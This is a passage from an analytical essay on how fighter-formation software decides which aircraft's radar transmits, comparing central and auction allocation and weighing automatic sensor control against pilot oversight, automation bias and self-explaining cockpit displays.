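| Aircraft 4 | Cannot see the target | 1,000 m | – | No |

The software chooses radar 2. Radar 1 would make the track 47 metres more accurate, but under this rule the track only has to meet the accuracy limit. Radar 3 would expose its aircraft least but leave the track too inaccurate.

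The result is sensitive to the limit. If the limit were 240 metres, radar 2 would miss it by about three metres, and the software would choose radar 1, with three times the exposure. With a limit of 400 metres, radar 3 would be good enough.

The choice also depends on which options the designers have allowed. Two measurements by radar 3 would reduce the error to about 272 metres, and if exposure penalties add up, they would total 0.2, less than the 0.3 for radar 2. But the target may turn before the second measurement is made, and the calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. If radar 3 has a misaligned antenna, both measurements will be wrong in the same direction.

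### Who sets the exposure costs

Suppose that aircraft 2 is approaching the enemy unseen, and a planner raises the aircraft's exposure cost from 0.3 to 1. The software then chooses radar 1, whose cost is 0.9. The target, track and radars haven't changed, but a different pilot is now exposed. The planner has made part of the decision in advance, perhaps hours before anyone knew about this target.

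The same happens with a rule that has no fixed limit and trades accuracy against exposure. Such a rule needs a weight, which can be stated as the number of metres of error that one unit of exposure is worth. The software then adds the weighted exposure to the merged error and picks the lowest total. For the four fighters, with the original costs, the choice changes as follows:

| Metres of error that one unit of exposure is worth | Choice |
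|---|---|
| Less than about 77 | Radar 1 |
| About 77 to 640 | Radar 2 |
| About 640 to 6,300 | Radar 3 |
| More than about 6,300 | No radar |

A cautious planner and a bold one could therefore give the same software opposite instructions without naming any aircraft. In *Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management*, Newman and DeSena (2013) describe a prototype from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that weights its choices by mission priorities. They say that one of the key problems is turning general goals into figures that a computer can optimise.

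The exposure costs are also partly guesses. *Mode Selection in Cognitive Radar Networks* (2023) gives a formula for the greatest distance at which an enemy can detect a radar. The formula depends on the radar's power and antenna, but also on the sensitivity and noise of the enemy's receiver, which the radar's owner may not know. *Sensing Security Oriented OFDM-ISAC Against Multi-Intercept Threats* (2025) assumes that the transmitting side does not know how an advanced reconnaissance aircraft decides that it has detected a signal. The evidence for an exposure cost of 0.3 is usually weaker than the evidence for an error of 250 metres, though the two figures may look equally precise.

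After aircraft 2 has transmitted, the enemy may know where it is, so another transmission gives away less. The designers could therefore lower the penalty for using radar 2 again, and the software would then tend to choose it repeatedly. Or they could raise the penalty because a missile may be on its way to aircraft 2, which would shift the work to another aircraft. Both choices are defensible, but they distribute the danger among the pilots very differently.

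Halmetoja told Deep Product Interviews that the Gripen E has automated emission-control settings, which crews can plan before a mission and adjust in the air. These settings could plausibly influence which aircraft's radar transmits, but Saab has not said that they do. If they do, the people who prepare the mission help choose which aircraft to expose.

### A central allocator or an auction

In a central system, one aircraft collects the tracks and the state of every sensor, calculates the best combination and sends out orders. *CC-OPI* (2026), a paper on drone swarms, notes that this can in principle find the best overall solution, but that it scales poorly and has a single point of failure. Scaling matters less with four fighters than in a swarm, but the single point of failure is still a problem because the enemy may shoot down the allocating aircraft or jam its link.

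The main alternative is an auction, in which each aircraft calculates what it can contribute and sends the others a bid. Much of the later work builds on the algorithm in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009). *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) describes the algorithm's steps and applies it to satellites. Each satellite first builds its own list of tasks without communicating. Because the lists overlap, the satellites then exchange messages and follow fixed rules to decide which satellite keeps each task. They repeat the two steps, and the final allocation is usually close to the best possible.

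For the four fighters, only an aircraft that can bring the error below 300 metres would bid, and its bid could be one minus its exposure cost. Aircraft 1 then bids 0.1 and aircraft 2 bids 0.7, so aircraft 2 wins, as it would with a central allocator.

*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (Niziolek, Draves and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation of 108 satellites that tracked a few dozen moving targets for 30 minutes. The satellites made about 50 percent of the theoretical maximum number of observations with central scheduling, and about 25 percent with an auction between teams of satellites. The auction's overall score was still within one percent of the central one, because repeated observations of the same target add less and less to the score. Conflicts over who owned a target disappeared after about 57 rounds of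 bidding.

The effect on the tracks was much larger. With central scheduling and central fusion, the system had a track within five kilometres of the true position for 36 percent of the targets, averaged over the run. Distributing only the fusion reduced this to 35 percent, although it produced more duplicate tracks and took longer to resolve them. Distributing the scheduling as well reduced it to 19 percent. The satellites measured only directions, so locating a target required two of them to observe it at the same time, and this happened for fewer targets under the auction. The score counted observations whether or not they were simultaneous, so it hardly reflected the loss.

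A fighter's radar measures distance by itself, so four fighters would probably lose less than the satellites did. The simulation also had an unusual surplus of sensors, tightly clustered targets and perfect communication. It is relevant to fighters mainly because it shows that an allocation can score well on the designers' own measure and still produce a poor picture.

*Distributed Multi-Sensor Control for Multi-Target Tracking Using Adaptive Complementary Fusion* (Blair, Gostar and colleagues, 2026) uses another distributed method, coordinate descent. Broadly, each sensor improves its own action while the others keep theirs unchanged, and the process repeats. In the paper's experiments, this method was more accurate and needed less computation than competing methods.

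### When the aircraft hold different pictures

In an auction, the aircraft can agree on which one transmits even if the data behind their bids are wrong. Suppose double counting has reduced the stated error in aircraft 2's data to 250 metres, while the other aircraft have the correct figure of 1,000. The software on aircraft 2 finds no shortfall and does not bid. Aircraft 1 wins with its bid of 0.1, which exposes the formation three times as much as necessary. If there is a duplicate track, the aircraft may instead hold two auctions for one bomber.

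Lost messages cause conflicts too. If aircraft 1 receives no bids from the others, its own bid is the highest it has, so it transmits at the same time as aircraft 2. Their combined exposure is then 1.2 instead of 0.3. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, explains that each member of a group can find the best allocation for its own data and still contradict the others. Most auctions can resolve such differences, but only if bids can reach every member, directly or through others. *CC-OPI* adds that the quality of the solutions falls substantially once communication drops below a certain level. Communication between fighters that manoeuvre hard under jamming may well drop that low.

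An auction can run without messages. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026), each robot estimates where the others are and runs the whole auction itself, using the same fixed rule. If their estimates agree, they arrive at the same assignments. This would suit a formation that wants to keep even its datalink silent. But if aircraft 1 calculates that aircraft 2 is best placed, and aircraft 2 calculates that aircraft 1 is, neither transmits and the track gets worse. The robots also settle their assignments only once every 20 time steps, by a majority of the interim results, so that they don't keep changing tasks. At one step a second, a fighter would wait up to 20 seconds for a new assignment.

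Sensors that each optimize only their own results can also get stuck in a poor arrangement. *Track selection in Multifunction Radars* (2017) uses game theory to study radars that choose their own targets without orders or negotiation. Suppose a good track is worth 1 to each of two aircraft, whichever one measures it, and transmitting carries a penalty of 0.9 for aircraft 1 but only 0.3 for aircraft 2. If aircraft 1 is already transmitting, aircraft 2 gains nothing by taking over. Aircraft 1 does not gain by stopping either, since a track worth 1 with a penalty of 0.9 is still better than no track. The arrangement is stable, even though aircraft 2 could transmit with a smaller penalty. Fighters in a formation are not rivals. Their software would avoid this problem if it counted the penalties for all four aircraft, but might not if it considered only its own aircraft.

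Designers also have to decide what a fighter does when it loses the link altogether. It can stay silent and risk losing the track, or transmit and risk exposing a second aircraft unnecessarily. Neither Saab nor Lockheed Martin has published what its software does in this case.

### Why the passive sensors come first

Often no radar has to transmit. Passive sensors add almost no exposure, so a rule that minimises exposure will use them first whenever they can meet the required quality. Some exposure remains when fighters combine bearings from these sensors, because they have to exchange data over a datalink, which transmits.

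A radar also tends to warn its target. The signal spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. When the distance doubles, the signal reaching the target falls to a quarter of its strength, but the returning echo falls to a sixteenth. A target with a good receiver can therefore usually detect the radar before the radar detects the target. According to Lemons and colleagues, the F-35's radar has features that make its signals harder for an enemy to intercept and use, which should reduce this disadvantage, but they give no figures.

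Newman and DeSena distinguish sensor management from ordinary control. A thermostat changes the temperature it measures, but a sensor manager is meant to improve information about something it does not influence. The assumption that sensing does not influence the target is reasonable for passive sensors but weak for a radar in combat, because the target's pilot may be warned of the radar and turn away, start jamming or attack.

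In *The passive and active periods for the intermittent use*, Bache (2013) studies this problem for a ship hunting a submarine with active sonar, and notes that it also applies to radar. The submarine can hear the sonar before the sonar can detect it, so a fast enough submarine always escapes if the sonar transmits all the time. Since a sonar that never transmits finds nothing, Bache looks for the best pattern of transmission and silence, with silent periods that let the ship get close enough to surprise the submarine.

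Passive data also shorten the radar's eventual transmission. In the earlier illustration, two fighters 20 kilometres apart located a target at 60 kilometres with an error of 2.3 kilometres in distance but only 0.4 kilometres sideways. A radar beam three degrees wide covers about three kilometres at that distance, so one beam position will almost certainly include the target and let the radar measure its distance more precisely. According to SLDinfo, the F-35's radar can see an area of about 10,000 square degrees, and searching all of it with the same beam would take roughly 1,100 positions.

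The passive sensors lose their advantage when the target switches off its radar or flies behind cloud. Suppose a track has an error of 250 metres in position and 20 metres a second in speed when the measurements stop. Even if the target flies straight on, the position error passes 300 metres after about eight seconds and 1,000 metres after 48. At that point a radar should transmit, as Halmetoja describes for the Gripen E.

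Waiting longer reduces the chance that a brief transmission will find the target. If the sideways error is 1,000 metres, a beam three kilometres wide finds the target nearly nine times in ten. If the error has grown to 3,000 metres, the same beam finds it only about four times in ten. When it misses, the radar has to search the surrounding area, transmitting for longer and giving the enemy more chances to detect it.

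## The case for leaving the sensors to the software

Saab adviser Jussi Halmetoja advises pilots who see a track get worse not to switch on the radar before the software does. The Strategist quotes him as telling pilots not to "go and do a lot of button-pressing", because "you can mess up the data fusion". He helps to sell the Gripen, but he also knows the work. He told Deep Product Interviews that he had flown more than 2,300 hours, served as a squadron pilot on the Viggen and the Gripen, and later managed the requirements for the Gripen E.

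Lockheed Martin's engineers reach a similar conclusion by considering what a fighter pilot's job should be. Lemons and colleagues write that the F-35 concept centred on "returning the pilot to the role of tactician", and that this principle drove the plan for the avionics. They say that setting up radar scans by hand took pilots "precious minutes". Skaff writes that the pilot "was relegated to the role of sensor manager", with little time left for tactics, because sensors were added one at a time, each with its own display and control panel.

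There are three arguments for leaving the sensors to the software. Software can reassign sensors faster than a person can, pilots can give more attention to tactics, and a pilot in one cockpit does not see what the rest of the formation needs.

### Speed and attention

The F-35's radar has no moving antenna, so a computer can point the beam almost instantly at whatever another sensor has detected. SLDinfo calls such tasks laborious for a pilot but easy for a computer.

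Suppose a pilot needs five seconds to notice that a track is out of date, choose a sensor and point it. Updating twelve tracks would take a minute, and by then the first would be out of date again. A radar under software control, at the 20 milliseconds per update used earlier, needs about a quarter of a second for all twelve. Four pilots working by hand would also have to agree by radio on who measures what.

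Speed also matters when an enemy attacks the sensors. According to Skaff, if an enemy defeats a sensor on one F-35, the fusion software excludes that sensor's data and uses another sensor or another aircraft's results. A pilot would have to notice the problem before doing the same. Skaff gives no test results for this. Software can probably recognise a blinded sensor more easily than one receiving plausible false echoes from an enemy.

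The speed argument is strongest for choices that come up every second, such as which track to update next. A person has time to make choices that last longer, such as whether one aircraft should stay silent for the next five minutes.

The argument about attention starts from the American colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Boyd held that the pilot who completes this cycle faster has a far better chance of winning. Skaff argues that automatic sensor control gives the pilot more time to decide and act. He compares a pilot absorbed in the displays to a driver who studies and adjusts the GPS and drives worse as a result, even though the adjustment is simple.

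### How one lock can affect four aircraft

An invented case illustrates the argument about the formation's needs. Four fighters share twelve tracks. Aircraft 1's radar refreshes six of them, and aircraft 3's radar refreshes the other six. Aircraft 2 and 4 keep their radars silent, and aircraft 2 is approaching the enemy undetected. Each track has an error of 250 metres in position and 20 metres a second in speed, and the position error must stay below 300 metres.

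The pilot of aircraft 1 wants a closer look at one target and locks the radar on it. The position error of that track falls to, say, 100 metres, but this radar stops updating the other five tracks. Even if those targets fly straight, their position errors pass 300 metres after about eight seconds and reach 470 metres after 20 seconds.

The software then looks for another sensor. If the passive sensors cannot measure the five targets well enough and the targets are outside the field of view of aircraft 3's radar, aircraft 2 may have to transmit and reveal itself. If its emission rules forbid that, the five tracks keep getting worse. The pilot of aircraft 1 has a better track and may not notice the harm, because it falls on the pilot of aircraft 2. The lock also bypasses the software's comparison of which radar could do the job with the least exposure.

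Losing radar updates can affect the number of symbols on the screen as well as their accuracy. Venable (2019) explains in *The F-35A Fighter Is the Most Dominant and Lethal Multi-Role Weapons System*, a Heritage Foundation report, that the radar is the F-35's most accurate sensor and that the fusion software uses the radar's track to reconcile the other sensors' tracks. When an F-35 turns away from a target and no other F-35 has its radar pointed there, the target may appear as several symbols. Something similar could happen to the five neglected tracks, although Venable does not discuss manual locks and the Gripen's software may behave differently.

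The example assumes that a lock takes up the whole radar, which is roughly true of an older radar that has to keep its antenna pointed at the target. An electronically steered radar can divide its time between tracking and searching. At 20 milliseconds per update, updating the chosen target five times a second would take 0.1 seconds, and updating each of the other five tracks once would take another 0.1. That leaves 0.8 seconds of every second for searching, with every track still updated. SLDinfo lists single-target tracking among the F-35 radar's functions, but neither Lockheed Martin nor Saab has published how much other work stops when a pilot selects it. The example is therefore closer to a worst case than to a description of either company's aircraft.

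### Tasks instead of settings

Saab's alternative to manual control is task-based command, in which the pilot states what to find and the software chooses the sensor settings. For example, Halmetoja says in Saab's *Gripen E's HMI is a Lot More Than Data Presentation* that a pilot can assign a search for a low-flying object that is hard to detect by radar, and the system optimises the settings for that search. He told Deep Product Interviews that a task can specify a type of target and a location, and that pilots can create one in the air or plan it before the flight. F-35 pilots can also ask the software for specific information or tell it to concentrate on a particular target, according to Aviation Today.

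In the invented case, the pilot of aircraft 1 would ask for a better track on the one target instead of locking the radar. The software could respond with a few extra radar updates or with bearings from another aircraft. Before moving a sensor, it could take into account the needs of the other eleven tracks, which it cannot do when the pilot locks the radar.

According to Saab, the pilot of a Gripen E can still exclude a sensor, or a single antenna, from the fusion, for example because of jamming or weather. The pilot can also still adjust the emission-control settings and see the indication of data quality.

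Saab's *Decisive Information Advantage within reach for the IAF*, a marketing page aimed at the Indian Air Force, says that the pilot decides what level of automation to use during a mission and that the system makes some decisions by itself.

These controls are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Halmetoja's advice. A pilot who excludes a sensor is deliberately changing the fusion, and Saab presumably offers the option because pilots will sometimes have a good reason to use it. An emission rule that keeps a radar silent takes it away from the formation more completely than a lock does, but it is less disruptive, mainly because the software can plan around it from the start. Saab does not explain what happens to the shared picture if four pilots choose four different levels of automation.

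Halmetoja trusts the sensor software because it behaves predictably. He attributes this to Saab using machine learning more for decision support, such as advice on how to launch a weapon and still survive, than for processing physical data. He adds that the processing of physical data has been tested in laboratories, in flight and in simulated environments.

Other work puts machine learning closer to the sensors. Trimble reports in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* that an AI model helped an F-35 identify objects in flight after the company had given its fusion system confusing inputs. This was a company demonstration, so F-35s in service may not have the function. Saab's experiments fit Halmetoja's division better. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Saab and the defence software company Helsing flew an AI agent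 called Centaur in a Gripen E against a real Gripen D. Centaur used the opponent's track from sensor data to fight the simulated long-range engagement.

If Halmetoja's reason is sound, it supports trusting the tracks more than trusting the advice a learned model derives from them. A pilot could reasonably accept the software's choice of radar and still question its suggestion about when to fire.

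### What pilots say about their workload

Pilots who have flown both the F-16 and the F-35 mostly support the claim about attention, but many of those quoted in public work for Lockheed Martin. Scott McLaren, a former US Air Force test pilot, moved from the F-16 to the F-35 in 2010 and joined Lockheed Martin in 2016. In November 2018 he described an imaginary ten-minute engagement to the defence writer Robbin Laird. In Laird's account, the F-16 pilot spends about eight minutes working out the situation, and the F-35 pilot less than one. McLaren explained that the F-16 pilot combines several displays mentally while talking on the radio, and loses part of the picture with each interruption.

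McLaren's figures illustrate his experience, and he did not claim to have timed anyone. They also cover several changes at once, including the merged picture, the datalink and automatic sensor control. Even if pilots did save seven minutes, the figures would not show how much of that came from automatic sensor control, because a pilot could have the merged picture and still point the radar by hand.

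The National Interest's *Sensor Fusion* quotes three more Lockheed Martin pilots. Chris Spinelli, who used to fly the F-16, says the F-35 gives him more situational awareness than any other aircraft he has flown, though he mentions having only a "few hours" in it. Tony Wilson says that fusion reduces workload and turns pilots into "true tacticians", but also that the F-35 has to be easy to fly because its pilot has so much else to manage. Monessa Balzhiser says that much still depends on how well a pilot can process a large and constantly changing amount of data. Wilson's second point and Balzhiser's remark suggest that some of the pilot's work has changed rather than disappeared.

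Air force pilots have less to gain from sales, although they too usually speak through organisations that support the aircraft. Hanche (2016), a Norwegian major with more than 2,200 hours in the F-16, wrote on his defence ministry's F-35 blog about a training mission in which four F-35s overcame an airborne threat, destroyed an air defence system and then hit four more targets. He thought the mission would have been "close to suicide" for four F-16s alone. This is evidence about the whole aircraft, including its stealth, and Hanche does not say how hard the pilots worked. He also acknowledges that the radar's software was not yet stable enough.

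Venable's interviews are the broadest source, although his report argues for buying the F-35 faster. He spoke to 30 F-35A pilots at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, after interviewing 31 others in 2016. Fifty-two of the 61 had flown other fighters, including the F-16. They rated the F-35 and their previous aircraft from 0 to 5 on qualities such as ease of use and sensor integration. These ratings measure how good the pilots thought the equipment was, not how much effort it took to use.

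The same pilots described new work unrelated to pointing sensors. The display inside the F-35's helmet caused so much trouble at night that some considered night aerial refuelling close to an emergency. A former F-16 weapons instructor said that night refuelling took his full attention, and a former A-10 instructor had closed one eye to land because the display gave him double vision. The problem dates from 2019 or earlier, and later helmets may have solved it. Even so, it shows that other equipment in the cockpit can take up the attention a pilot saves on the sensors.

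Nobody appears to have published a measured comparison of pilots' workload in the F-16 and the F-35, or in one fighter with automatic and manual sensor control. Pilots can rate their effort on standard scales, and instruments can record their heart rate and eye movements. Researchers have already used such methods in F-35 simulators. A useful experiment would have the same pilots fly the same missions with the same merged picture, sometimes with automatic sensor control and sometimes with manual control. It would also record whether they made better tactical decisions with automatic control, since spare attention is only valuable if pilots use it well.

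Manufacturers disagree about what workload to promise pilots. Halmetoja says that the point of sensor fusion is "a constant low workload", and that a company that cannot provide it has failed its pilots. The F-35's designers gave up that aim and sought a workload that one pilot can manage. In SLDinfo's *Shaping a Manageable Workload for the Pilot*, they call low workload "not realistic" in an area dense with targets and modern threats.

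### When a manual change is worth the cost

The pilot in the invented case did harm by locking the radar without knowing what it was doing for the rest of the formation. A pilot who knows this can lock the radar without doing harm. A five-second lock would leave the other five tracks with errors of about 270 metres, which is within the limit. After ten seconds the errors would be about 320 metres, slightly over the limit. Most pilots would probably accept the larger errors if the locked target had just fired a missile at the formation.

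The pilot may also have information the software lacks. A controller may have reported by voice that one aircraft is an airliner in distress, or the pilot may see through the canopy that the software has misidentified an aircraft. The software serves the whole formation only as far as its priorities match what the formation needs at that moment. When they don't match, leaving the controls alone could do more damage than a temporary gap in five tracks.

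The arguments from speed and attention also do not rule out an occasional change by the pilot. Two interventions of five seconds each take less than two percent of a ten-minute engagement. Constant adjustment would use up the time the software is supposed to save, and Halmetoja may object only to "a lot of button-pressing".

Designers could reduce the risk by showing pilots the consequences of a change before they make it. Saab says on its page for the Indian Air Force that the Gripen E suggests weapons, manoeuvres and countermeasures, and shows the outcome of each option. A similar function for the sensors could warn that a lock will interrupt five tracks and may force aircraft 2 to transmit. Saab has not said that the Gripen E has such a function. Pilots would also need enough practice to judge such a warning within seconds, and those who normally leave the sensors to the software may get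 little.

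## The case for a pilot who can question and correct the software

Pilots who leave the sensor controls alone still have to decide how far to trust what the screen shows. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argue that pilots can't do this well if the cockpit shows only the finished picture. A pilot who can't see why a track looks as it does has no reason to rely on it more in one situation than in another, and will be poorly prepared to take over if the software fails. The specialists want the cockpit to show how good the data are and to let the pilot correct the software.

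### Trust that matches reliability

Much of this work builds on *Trust in Automation* (2004), in which John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. A pilot who trusts the software too much follows false tracks, while one who trusts it too little spends time checking good ones or switches on a radar that should have stayed silent. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named these mistakes in 1997 as misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (neglecting it).

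Calibrated trust also has to change with the circumstances. Suppose the software identifies 99 percent of objects correctly when the link is clear and 70 percent when it is jammed, and that the link is jammed one eighth of the time. Its overall accuracy is then about 95 percent. A pilot who always trusts it at that level will trust it slightly too little when the link is clear and far too much when it is jammed. To do better, the pilot needs some sign that conditions have changed, and Halmetoja's advice to trust the system does not provide one.

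Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996 for people's tendency to rely on a system's output instead of examining the evidence themselves. A pilot may miss an aircraft because the software raised no alarm, or accept a wrong identity although other evidence contradicts it. Sensor fusion can hide that evidence. In the F-15E that Skaff describes, the radar and electronic-warfare displays could show the officer conflicting information, so the officer knew to check. Once software has merged the data, the pilot sees one symbol and may never learn that the sensors conflicted.

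People sometimes trust automation too little. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study that found aversion to military algorithms rather than automation bias, especially when the risk to bystanders was high. The study also found that explanations reduced the aversion. Designers therefore can't assume that every pilot needs a warning against trusting the software too much.

### A pilot who only watches

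In the late 1980s, McDaniel, who worked at a US Air Force laboratory, warned in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* that people are unreliable monitors. The paper's examples came from airliners. One crew let an L-1011 descend into a Florida swamp on autopilot while they dealt with a faulty warning light. Another crew, busy with a failing engine, ignored the instruments of a Boeing 747 until it rolled out of control and fell 30,000 feet. Each airliner had a crew of three, so one person could have kept watching, but a fighter pilot usually flies alone.

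In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied why people are slow to take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the system took longer to decide on their own afterwards. They had seen the same information as the others but understood less of what it meant. Partial automation did less harm, probably because people who make some of the decisions have to keep thinking about the problem.

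Neither the accidents nor the experiment involved sensor fusion, but a fused picture that is nearly always right gives a pilot just as little reason to keep checking. Bergsten, Lundberg and Alfredson applied the argument to fighters in *A Human Factors Approach to Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft* (2019), writing that complex automation with hidden workings can leave pilots confused about what it is doing and why. Bergsten and Alfredson worked at Saab, so the concern also exists within that company, even though its adviser tells pilots to leave the controls alone.

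If pilots checked the automation constantly, they would use up the attention it is supposed to free. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes how pilots divide their attention between monitoring the automation and their other tasks as a key challenge for future cockpits.

### What Swedish pilots asked for

Two Gripen pilots gave some of the most specific public comments on shared data. Helldin, Erlandsson and colleagues interviewed them separately, for about an hour each, for *Situational Adapting System supporting Team Situation Awareness* (2010). The pilots had between 650 and 1,500 flight hours. One interview covered teamwork and the other covered threats, and both used a reconnaissance mission as the example.

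One pilot, when asked whether everyone in the team needs the same picture, answered that it matters more for each to have a correct one. With shared data, four identical screens can all show the same mistake. The interviews also included a request to attach a quality measure to information before it goes out to the team. But the pilots also wanted less on their screens, with the software picking out what mattered at that moment.

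One of the two pilots wanted a display of the areas the others' radars were covering, so that the team could search faster. The display would also help with the manual lock described earlier, because the pilot would see which area was about to lose its radar coverage. Neither pilot wanted it to show each team member's role, because they trained extensively for that.

The interviewees doubted that software could judge which threat a pilot should deal with. They said the aircraft has no information about where the pilot intends to fly, and that pilots often have several reasons for what they do. Two interviews with different subjects are very thin evidence, and some of these wishes may be one man's opinion. Later Gripens may also have some of the features the interviewees wanted, including, by Halmetoja's account, an indication of data quality.

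Ulrika Ohlander's thesis, *Towards Enhanced Tactical Support Systems*, draws on interviews with ten fighter pilots about teamwork. It concludes that the most important abilities during a mission are monitoring each other, adapting and communicating. In an earlier round of interviews, six pilots with 1,000 to 3,000 flight hours considered a situation in which one fighter approaches an enemy with its radar silent and depends on another's measurements. They ranked eight elements of teamwork, such as leadership and mutual trust. Confirmed communication, in which the receiver acknowledges a message, and a shared understanding of the task ranked highest on average. Five of the six also picked out the ability to notice that something has changed, work out what it means and make a new plan.

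These answers concern trust between pilots, not trust in software. They matter here because pilots now do much of the monitoring on the screen. A pilot who sees that a wingman's radar has started transmitting may think the wingman made that decision when the software did.

Ohlander also sent a questionnaire to designers of fighter cockpits. They wanted to observe pilots at work more often and involve them more as testers, but most did not want pilots to make the design decisions. An earlier Swedish thesis, *Human-centred automation*, recommends giving software developers a style guide for fighter automation so that they receive advice about the pilot's needs.

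### Automation that explains itself

Saab and Linköping University have worked on such explanations since 2017. The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova put 8.06 million kronor into a project that ran until June 2023, according to its summary, *Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft*. The project's stated results are publications, the intended level of technical maturity, and a licentiate degree (a Swedish degree below the doctorate) for one PhD student. A follow-up with another million kronor ended in August 2024. Vinnova lists a prototype description, a trial plan and an academic publication, but no trial results. The project members wrote these summaries themselves.

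Part of the research moved from explaining software to pilots towards building software that takes account of a pilot's intentions. Linköping University describes this as the goal, for use with unmanned wingmen. *Modelling situated intent for human-autonomy teaming* (2024) draws on seven interviews and argues that an intention is more than a goal, because it includes the choices a person has committed to and the constraints behind them. This supports the two Gripen pilots' objection, since a list of targets and waypoints would not show the software why the pilot was flying a particular route.

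The work continued in a Swedish–Brazilian project. In *Human Factors and HMI for Future Air Domain* (2025), Alfredson, Villani and colleagues described a display that explains an unmanned wingman's behaviour. They have to decide what to explain, when and in what form, and how far pilots can adjust the explanations. They assume that explanations will help most in training, and that some may also be useful in flight when something unfamiliar or unexpected happens. After a short introduction, pilots will test the display over two sessions in a simulator with a large touchscreen.

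When Alfredson and colleagues presented the project in October 2025, the Brazilian team had finished one set of tests, on landing a drone over a delayed radio link, and was still analysing the data. The remaining steps were to complete the six prototypes and run the experiments. After eight years of work, nobody appears to have published a trial of self-explaining automation with fighter pilots, and the planned tests concern unmanned wingmen more than sensor fusion. The Swedish work is therefore good evidence that Saab's engineers take the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that explanations solve it.

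### What a display could show

The table compares five things that a cockpit could show about a track or a radar.

| Information | What it helps the pilot notice | What it can miss | Cost to the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality value | A track that is too poor for the purpose | Errors unknown to the software | Low if the symbol itself shows it |
| Source aircraft | Several bad tracks from one aircraft | Errors common to all the aircraft | Low for one source, higher for four |
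| Age of the data | A track without recent measurements | A recent measurement that is wrong | Low |
| Rival identities | A close call, such as fighter or airliner | A type missing from the software's files | High, because the pilot has to compare them |
| Reason a radar was switched on | Which problem the software is trying to solve | Whether the exposure was worth it | A short message, often at a busy moment |

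Showing all of this all the time would give the pilot too much to read. With twelve tracks, the first four items alone come to 48 entries. If each takes half a second to read, the pilot needs 24 seconds for all of them, and a target flying at 300 metres a second covers more than seven kilometres in that time.

The quality value is the obvious first thing to show the pilot, and a symbol could show it without text, for example by becoming fainter or gaining an outline as large as the likely error. But double counting can make the quality value better than it should be. The age of the data is a partial check because it does not depend on the covariance, but it has to be counted from when the measurement was made, not from when the message arrived.

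A label showing which aircraft supplied a track is most useful when something has gone wrong. If every doubtful track comes from aircraft 3, the pilot has a good idea where the fault is. During normal flight the label mostly adds clutter, so it could appear only when the pilot selects a track.

Showing the pilot rival identities for a contact addresses automation bias most directly. A symbol marked only as an enemy doesn't show whether the software is 95 percent confident or 60 percent, or what else the contact might be. It matters a great deal whether the alternative is a different enemy fighter or an airliner. A sensible rule might therefore be to show the second identity only if it would change what the pilot is allowed to do. This is consistent with McDaniel's rules, which require a cockpit to show only relevant information and to mark any of it that is uncertain.

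The software could explain why it is switching on a radar in a message as short as "track 7 poor". If the message arrives after the radar is on, it can only reassure the pilot, because the enemy may already have detected the signal. McDaniel describes a form of automation that announces an action, waits for a fixed time and goes ahead unless the operator objects. For a track with a 250-metre position error and a 15-metre-a-second speed error, a five-second delay would add only about 11 metres to the position error, as long as the target flies straight. Such a delay would suit a decision to end radio silence, but it would not work for a radar already in use, which may choose a new target 50 times a second.

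The best recent evidence on the drawbacks of explanations comes from the US Army, the main operator of helicopters. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators do four sessions of a computer exercise with several simultaneous tasks. Software could take over some of the work when it calculated that the workload warranted it. In half the sessions, the display showed the automation's state and reasons. The researchers had expected these explanations to reduce workload, but the explanations increased it. The aviators also handled the simultaneous tasks less efficiently and understood the situation less well when they had the explanations.

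The explanations described the automation's own activity, so the result counts more against continuous explanations of what the radars are doing than against a quality mark on a track. In another experiment, fighter pilots identified objects more slowly but more accurately when the display added a suggested class and the sensor values behind it. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, likewise finds that such information can improve performance and the calibration of trust, though it may also add work and slow decisions. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving explanations off by default and offering them on demand or in particular phases of a flight. For a fighter, that would mean showing age and quality in the track symbol and letting the pilot call up the rest with one touch.

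### When the link fails

Suppose fighter B is approaching an enemy aircraft with its radar silent, and fighter A is supplying the track over the datalink. The track has a typical position error of 250 metres and a typical speed error of 15 metres a second. Then the link fails. B's software can only move the symbol forward at the last known speed. If the two errors are independent and the target flies straight, the position error σ after t seconds follows from:

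σ² = 250² + (15 × t)²

The next table also gives the chance that a radar beam three kilometres wide would find the target on the first try. The calculation includes only sideways error, not height.

| Time since the last measurement | Typical position error | Chance of finding the target |
|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 300 m | Almost certain |
| 30 seconds | 515 m | Almost certain |
| 60 seconds | 930 m | About 9 in 10 |
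| 120 seconds | 1,820 m | About 6 in 10 |

If the target reverses course in a 5 g turn just after the link fails and flies away at 300 metres a second, after a minute it is about 30 kilometres from where the symbol shows it. Tracking software normally allows for some manoeuvring, so its stated error would grow faster than in the table, but no reasonable allowance covers 30 kilometres. The most useful information on B's screen is then the age of the track. A pilot who reads "60 seconds" knows that the target may have turned, and without that warning might steer towards the wrong place.

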